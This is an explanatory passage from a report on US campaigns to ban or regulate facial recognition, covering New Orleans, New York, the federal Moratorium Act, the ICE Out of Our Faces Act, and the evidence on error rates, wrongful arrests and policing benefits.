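The New Orleans ban followed a revelation that police had been using facial recognition through the FBI and the state police, though the city had denied it for years. The council approved the ban 6 to 1, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance*. To get it passed, supporters dropped most of the oversight requirements in the original draft, including regular reports on the city's other surveillance systems.

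The New Orleans ban lasted about a year and a half. In July 2022, after a rise in homicides and pressure from the mayor and police leaders, the council allowed searches in certain criminal investigations. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) gives the vote as 5 to 2, and Police Magazine (2022) as 4 to 2. Two weeks later the council required police to report their requests every quarter and barred them from using the technology to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults. A requirement for a judge's approval was removed from the ordinance because the judges said they did not understand the technology well enough.

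Meanwhile, individual officers were using a much more powerful system run by Project NOLA, a non-profit headed by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. It has about 5,000 cameras, some of which can recognise faces on a watch list and send officers live alerts. The non-profit had no contract with the city. Officers downloaded an app, Lagarde said in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, and the Washington Post exposed the system in May. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the 2022 rules allowed facial recognition but not live searches by an outside organisation.

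The cameras helped police that same month by spotting two men who had escaped from jail. The matches came less than ten minutes after the state police sent in the men's details, and officers caught one of them. The superintendent asked the council to loosen the rules. The council postponed a decision in September, as Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported, and ultimately did not authorise the network.

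The pause was incomplete. Emails obtained by a privacy researcher show that officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects in November 2025 (Stanley, 2026, *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*). The department dismissed the researcher's complaint, saying that sending a photo was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley, an ACLU analyst, infers that the practice continues but acknowledges having no proof after November. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that police regained remote access to the cameras after a meeting that month, but not the live alerts. Both accounts can be true because officers can email photos without receiving alerts.

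The Moratorium Act would restrict the FBI more than Project NOLA. Federal agencies, which were still receiving Project NOLA's alerts in May 2025, would have to stop using them. The network could keep running because the bill does not cover private operators, and state and city police could keep using it if they gave up a federal grant. Further limits would require New Orleans to enforce its own ordinance or extend it to private cameras, as Portland did.

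### Ban the Scan in New York

Private use of facial recognition is also the immediate target in New York City, where Fight for the Future belongs to Ban the Scan, a coalition of 27 organisations. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, launched the campaign with 20 other groups in May 2024, initially to support four state bills.

The coalition now also supports two city bills. Councilmember Shahana Hanif's Int 0213 would stop stores, arenas and other businesses open to the public from identifying customers by face, voice, gait or other biometrics. Customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. Int 0428 would restrict landlords. The council's technology committee heard both bills on 2 March 2026, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Council Members, Advocates Rally Against Facial Recognition Before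 City Council Considers Bans* (2026).

Fight for the Future has been more visible here than in most earlier local campaigns. Greer, now its director, helped organise a rally on 14 August outside Madison Square Garden, whose owner has used facial recognition to turn away lawyers from firms suing the company. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) notes that hacked company files included a three-page dossier on her. A spokesperson for the venue replied that people have always recognised each other's faces and that this is now simply done electronically.

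According to Guerrero (2026), in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*, Hanif's bill had 26 sponsors on the 51-member council at the start of August and 28 by the rally. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration backed it. The landlord bill had neither a majority nor the support of the city's consumer protection commissioner. Speaker Julie Menin had endorsed neither bill, and Hanif's still needed her backing despite its majority. On 13 November, when the council banned the use of personal data to set individual prices, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project was still calling on it to ban facial recognition in businesses.

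Neither city bill would restrict the New York police, who ran more than 22,000 facial recognition searches between 2016 and 2019. One of the four state bills would ban police use, and the others cover businesses, landlords and schools. In November 2026, Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* still listed all four as active.

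## The bill's return and the dispute over banning or regulating, 2021 to 2026

Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so the sponsors of the Moratorium Act reintroduced it on 15 June 2021, 7 March 2023 and 25 September 2026. Markey, Merkley, Jayapal and Pressley backed every version, and Rep. Rashida Tlaib, who represents part of Detroit, has been a lead sponsor since 2021.

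The bill's text has barely changed since 2020. The U.S. Senate's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2021* (2021) keeps the 2020 bill's federal ban, grant condition and right for affected people to sue. The U.S. Senate's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* (2023) changes only the title and one definition, where "Federal Government" became "United States Government". Neither version raised the penalty for states and cities that kept the technology. The 2026 bill has the same main elements, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

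Support has not grown either. The 2021 figures below come from ProPublica's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2021* (2021) for the House and LegiScan's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2021* (2021) for the Senate. The 2023 figures come from LegiScan's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* (2023) and its companion page on the Senate bill.

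| Introduced | Sponsors in the House | Sponsors in the Senate | Committee action after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 18 | 5 | None |
| June 2021 | 17 | 6 | None |
| March 2023 | 15 | 6 | None |
| September 2026 | 9 at introduction | 4 at introduction | Not yet passed |

No Republican has signed any version of the bill. But Republican opposition does not fully explain its failure, because in 2021 Democrats controlled both chambers and the committees that received it. Although members of both parties appeared to agree that police use of facial recognition seriously threatened privacy and civil rights, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Recognizing the Threats* (2021), they did not agree on the bill's moratorium as the remedy.

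The current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the 2026 bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it a fifth time.

### The group's statements

Fight for the Future backed the bill in 2021 and again in 2023, and its campaigns director, Caitlin Seeley George, spoke for it both times. In 2021 she wrote mostly about racism in policing and said the technology "should be abolished". In Fight for the Future's *Massive coalition throws weight behind reintroduced facial recognition ban bill* (2023), she cited wrongful arrests of Black men, database breaches, and the spread of facial recognition to the tax and airport security agencies. She added that any lawmaker who claimed to care about privacy and justice "must prove it" by supporting the bill.

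*Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023) lists 24 organisations in the coalition, including Fight for the Future, up from 13 on the sponsors' first list in 2020. Their aims differed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted a pause until someone had evaluated whether the government should use facial recognition at all, and until strict rules were in place. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called government face surveillance harmful "even under strict regulations or if the technology was 100% accurate", which is close to Fight for the Future's view.

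There is no known record of Fight for the Future endorsing the September 2026 bill. IANS names five supporting organisations, and the group is not among them. But the list is only a selection, and the group had backed all three earlier versions, so its omission is weak evidence that it withheld support.

### Mobile Fortify and the ICE Out of Our Faces Act

The group did endorse a narrower bill in February 2026. Its sponsors were responding partly to Mobile Fortify, a phone app that US immigration agents use to scan faces and search government databases. In September 2025 Markey, Merkley and Senator Ron Wyden asked ICE to stop using it, according to the Office of Sen. Edward J. Markey's *Markey, Wyden, and Merkley Demand ICE Stop Using Mobile Facial Recognition App* (2025). They also asked the agency to explain by 2 October how it had developed and tested the app. They got no answer, and Markey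 repeated the request in November.

On 5 February 2026 the three senators and Jayapal introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. Its prohibition, quoted in Ars Technica's *"ICE Out of Our Faces Act" would ban ICE and CBP use* (2026), applies almost the same words as the Moratorium Act to immigration officers. The new bill goes further by ordering agencies to delete the data they have already collected and, according to EFF's *Yes to the "ICE Out of My Face Act"*, by directly binding some local police who work with immigration agents. The Moratorium Act only threatens local governments with the loss of a grant.

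Lia Holland, who had testified for Portland's ban, wrote Fight for the Future's endorsement, *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026). Holland called a ban on ICE's use "a great start" and asked for bans on city and state governments and on businesses open to the public. Otherwise, Holland argued, ICE could get the same information from a shop's cameras or a local office that shares its data. The bill would bar immigration officers from using such results, but the shop could keep collecting them. As San Francisco and Austin showed, a ban on using other people's searches is hard to enforce while those searches continue.

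### Unequal errors

Fight for the Future makes several claims against police use of facial recognition, which need different evidence. One is that the technology makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The bill's sponsors still say, as they did in 2020, that Black, Brown and Asian people are "up to 100 times" more likely to be misidentified than white men.

The figure comes from a December 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photos of 8 million people. In one-to-one matching, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Mills (2026) also notes this in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*.

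This ratio does not directly apply to police searches, which are one-to-many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 10 million pairs of white faces and 1 in 100,000 pairs of Black faces. Both errors would be rare at a passport gate, where the software makes one comparison per traveller. Now suppose police search a million photos, all of people of the same race as the suspect:

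White suspect: 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.1 expected false matches

Black suspect: 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 expected false matches

A disparity that hardly matters at the gate could matter a great deal in the search. But real databases are mixed, and search algorithms do not always simply repeat one-to-one matching. Without a similarity threshold, every search also returns wrong faces, whatever the suspect's race.

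NIST tested one-to-many search separately, using 1.6 million police booking photos. False matches were more common for Black women, but with some algorithms the researchers detected no difference between groups. This supports the industry's reply that the problem lies in particular products, which police can avoid buying.

Overall accuracy has also improved. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2020 that the best algorithm in NIST's tests had an error rate of 0.08 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the best in 2014. But he noted that one leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1 percent on booking photos to 9.3 percent on pictures taken in uncontrolled conditions. The second figure is the better guide to police work, because police seldom have a posed photo of the suspect they are trying to identify.

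More recent British results are closer to what police do. In December 2025 the Guardian reported on the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software that British forces used to search their national database. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database produced false matches for 0.04 percent of white people, 4 percent of Asian people and 5.5 percent of Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9 percent. The rate for Black people was thus more than a hundred times the rate for white people, though only for one algorithm at one setting. The laboratory found no errors from a different algorithm at a medium threshold.

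Police chiefs had known of the bias since 2024 and had raised the threshold to reduce it. The Guardian found that they reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent.

### Wrongful arrests

Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 14 people after trusting a facial recognition match, according to an ACLU count cited by the Substack newsletter debatearguments. The ACLU filed two more lawsuits over such arrests in 2026, one in Maryland in April and one in Florida in June, Mills reported.

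The fourteen known cases are few compared with the more than 22,000 times New York police alone used facial recognition in about three years, but they are a minimum. Police often leave the search out of their reports, so a person who accepts a plea deal or whose case collapses may never learn of it. The count therefore cannot be used to calculate an error rate or how much more often the mistakes affect Black people. It does show that officers reviewing the candidate matches have repeatedly failed to catch mistakes.

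### Tracking by accurate systems

More accurate software would reduce wrongful arrests. But the group also claims that facial recognition lets a government follow people who have done nothing wrong, and more accurate software would make that easier.

Mobile Fortify is the group's strongest example. In Free Press' *Q&A with Sen. Ed Markey*, Markey said the app compares a scan with 1.2 billion faces, "nearly four times as many people as live in the United States". The database presumably holds several photos of many people, so it may cover fewer people than that, but the app can still identify many who have never been suspects. ICE does not let people refuse a scan and keeps the data for 15 years, according to EPIC (2026).

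According to Biometric Update's *Senators call on ICE to halt use of facial recognition*, Markey and his colleagues argued that people who expect the government to identify them may be less willing to "move, assemble, or appear in public". The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence on errors. The newsletter debatearguments cites research on Russia, where mass protests "practically disappeared" after the authorities combined facial recognition with repressive laws. The laws alone might have deterred many protesters, so the case does not show how much facial recognition contributed.

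The best reply is a warrant requirement. If agents needed a judge's approval, based on evidence against a particular person, they could search for a murder suspect but could not scan strangers on the street to identify them. The courts have been moving in this direction with other technology. According to EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that geofence searches, in which police obtain data on the phones in a certain area, violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. That ruling does not settle whether the same reasoning protects a face in public.

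A warrant requirement would limit who gets searched, but the database would remain. Later officials could search it under looser rules or ignore the existing ones. Fight for the Future objects to the ability to run these searches, so in its view even a strict warrant law leaves the main danger in place.

### Everyday uses

The group's third claim is that everyday uses make face scanning normal, and it objects to face payment and queue scanners on that basis. In May 2021 the group began pressing retailers not to scan shoppers' or workers' faces, and Walmart and Kroger told it they had no plans to do so.

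Industry can reply that these uses are voluntary and often rely on one-to-one matching. Travellers can still opt out of face scans at US airport security checkpoints. But voluntary and compulsory uses can coexist. According to Mills, Customs and Border Protection was extending facial recognition to all foreign travellers at ports of entry during 2026.

The group has not shown that the first leads to the second, and this is the least supported of its claims. One prominent case is evidence against it. In February 2022 the Internal Revenue Service dropped its plan to make taxpayers scan their faces to open an online account, after an outcry that Fight for the Future had helped to organise. Millions of Americans were already unlocking their phones by face, and many of them evidently still objected when a government agency demanded a scan.

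### The value to police and the nuclear comparison

Police and industry say a ban would sacrifice real benefits. When the bill returned in 2021, the Security Industry Association, a trade group, opposed it and listed cases in which facial recognition had helped. According to SecurityInfoWatch, these included identifying people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, reuniting trafficking victims with their families, and detecting false documents at airports. Several of these are federal uses that the bill would end unless Congress authorised them again. The association's members sell the technology, and its examples do not show how many of the cases investigators would have solved without facial recognition. Even so, some of the cases involve serious crimes, and the bill has no exception for emergencies.

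The best statistical evidence of a benefit comes from *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, 2024), which compared changes in crime between cities whose police adopted facial recognition and cities whose police did not. It covered 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, but not with wider racial gaps in arrests for violent crimes. However, police departments chose whether and when to adopt the technology. Those that did may have introduced other technology or tactics at the same time, which could account for some of the fall in violence. A 2022 study by several of the same researchers, by contrast, found wider racial disparities in arrests where police used facial recognition. Together, the studies make it hard to rule out a benefit or say how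 large it is.

Fight for the Future argues that facial recognition's threat to society outweighs any good it might do. "Facial recognition is like nuclear or biological weapons," George wrote in 2021. Governments regulate some harmful products, such as alcohol and cigarettes, with age limits and taxes, and accept that some harm will continue, but most have agreed to ban biological weapons entirely.

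The comparison to biological weapons makes the group's reasoning clear. If the worst outcome is a government that can identify every critic, and if nobody can undo it afterwards, then a few hundred additional arrests do not justify the risk. The second condition is the weak point, because a legislature can shut down a face database and order its deletion, as the ICE Out of Our Faces Act would do, whereas a biological weapon can kill thousands of people before anyone can respond. The group would presumably say that a government with such a database is unlikely to give it up, but San Francisco, Boston and Minneapolis are counterexamples to that prediction, at least at city level.

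George also said that "daily examples" of discriminatory policing far outnumber the cases in which facial recognition has identified wrongdoers. She gave no figures, and the Metropolitan Police's 962 arrests in a single year suggest that the number of such identifications is not small.

### Whether rules can work: the Williams settlement

Robert Williams and Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed to change how its police use facial recognition, according to the ACLU, which represented him. Officers may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result, or put a matched person in a photo lineup without independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The department had to train its officers in the technology's risks and review every case since 2017 in which it had used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal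 court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The rule on lineups matters because software that searches for similar faces tends to find people who look like the culprit, so a witness can easily misidentify them too. After Williams's arrest, Detroit had a policy of treating matches only as leads. Yet in February 2023 its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. The software had picked out an old photo of her, and the victim then chose her from a lineup, so police had a witness as well as a match. The settlement's rule would have protected Woodruff if officers had followed it, whereas a rule against arresting on a match alone would not have.

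Officers elsewhere have often not followed such rules. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), the Washington Post examined 23 police departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence against them. Courts can make violations easier to discover. In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Miles* that prosecutors must disclose any use of facial recognition in an investigation and explain how it contributed to the case, according to EPIC. Defendants who know about a search can challenge it, but the ruling does not help people whom police scan and never charge.

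The Post's findings support the group's claim that rules fail in practice, but police in San Francisco and Austin also evaded bans. A ban is still easier to audit, because any search breaks it and an auditor needs only to find out whether one took place. To check compliance in Detroit, an auditor must work out what evidence the detectives had before each lineup.
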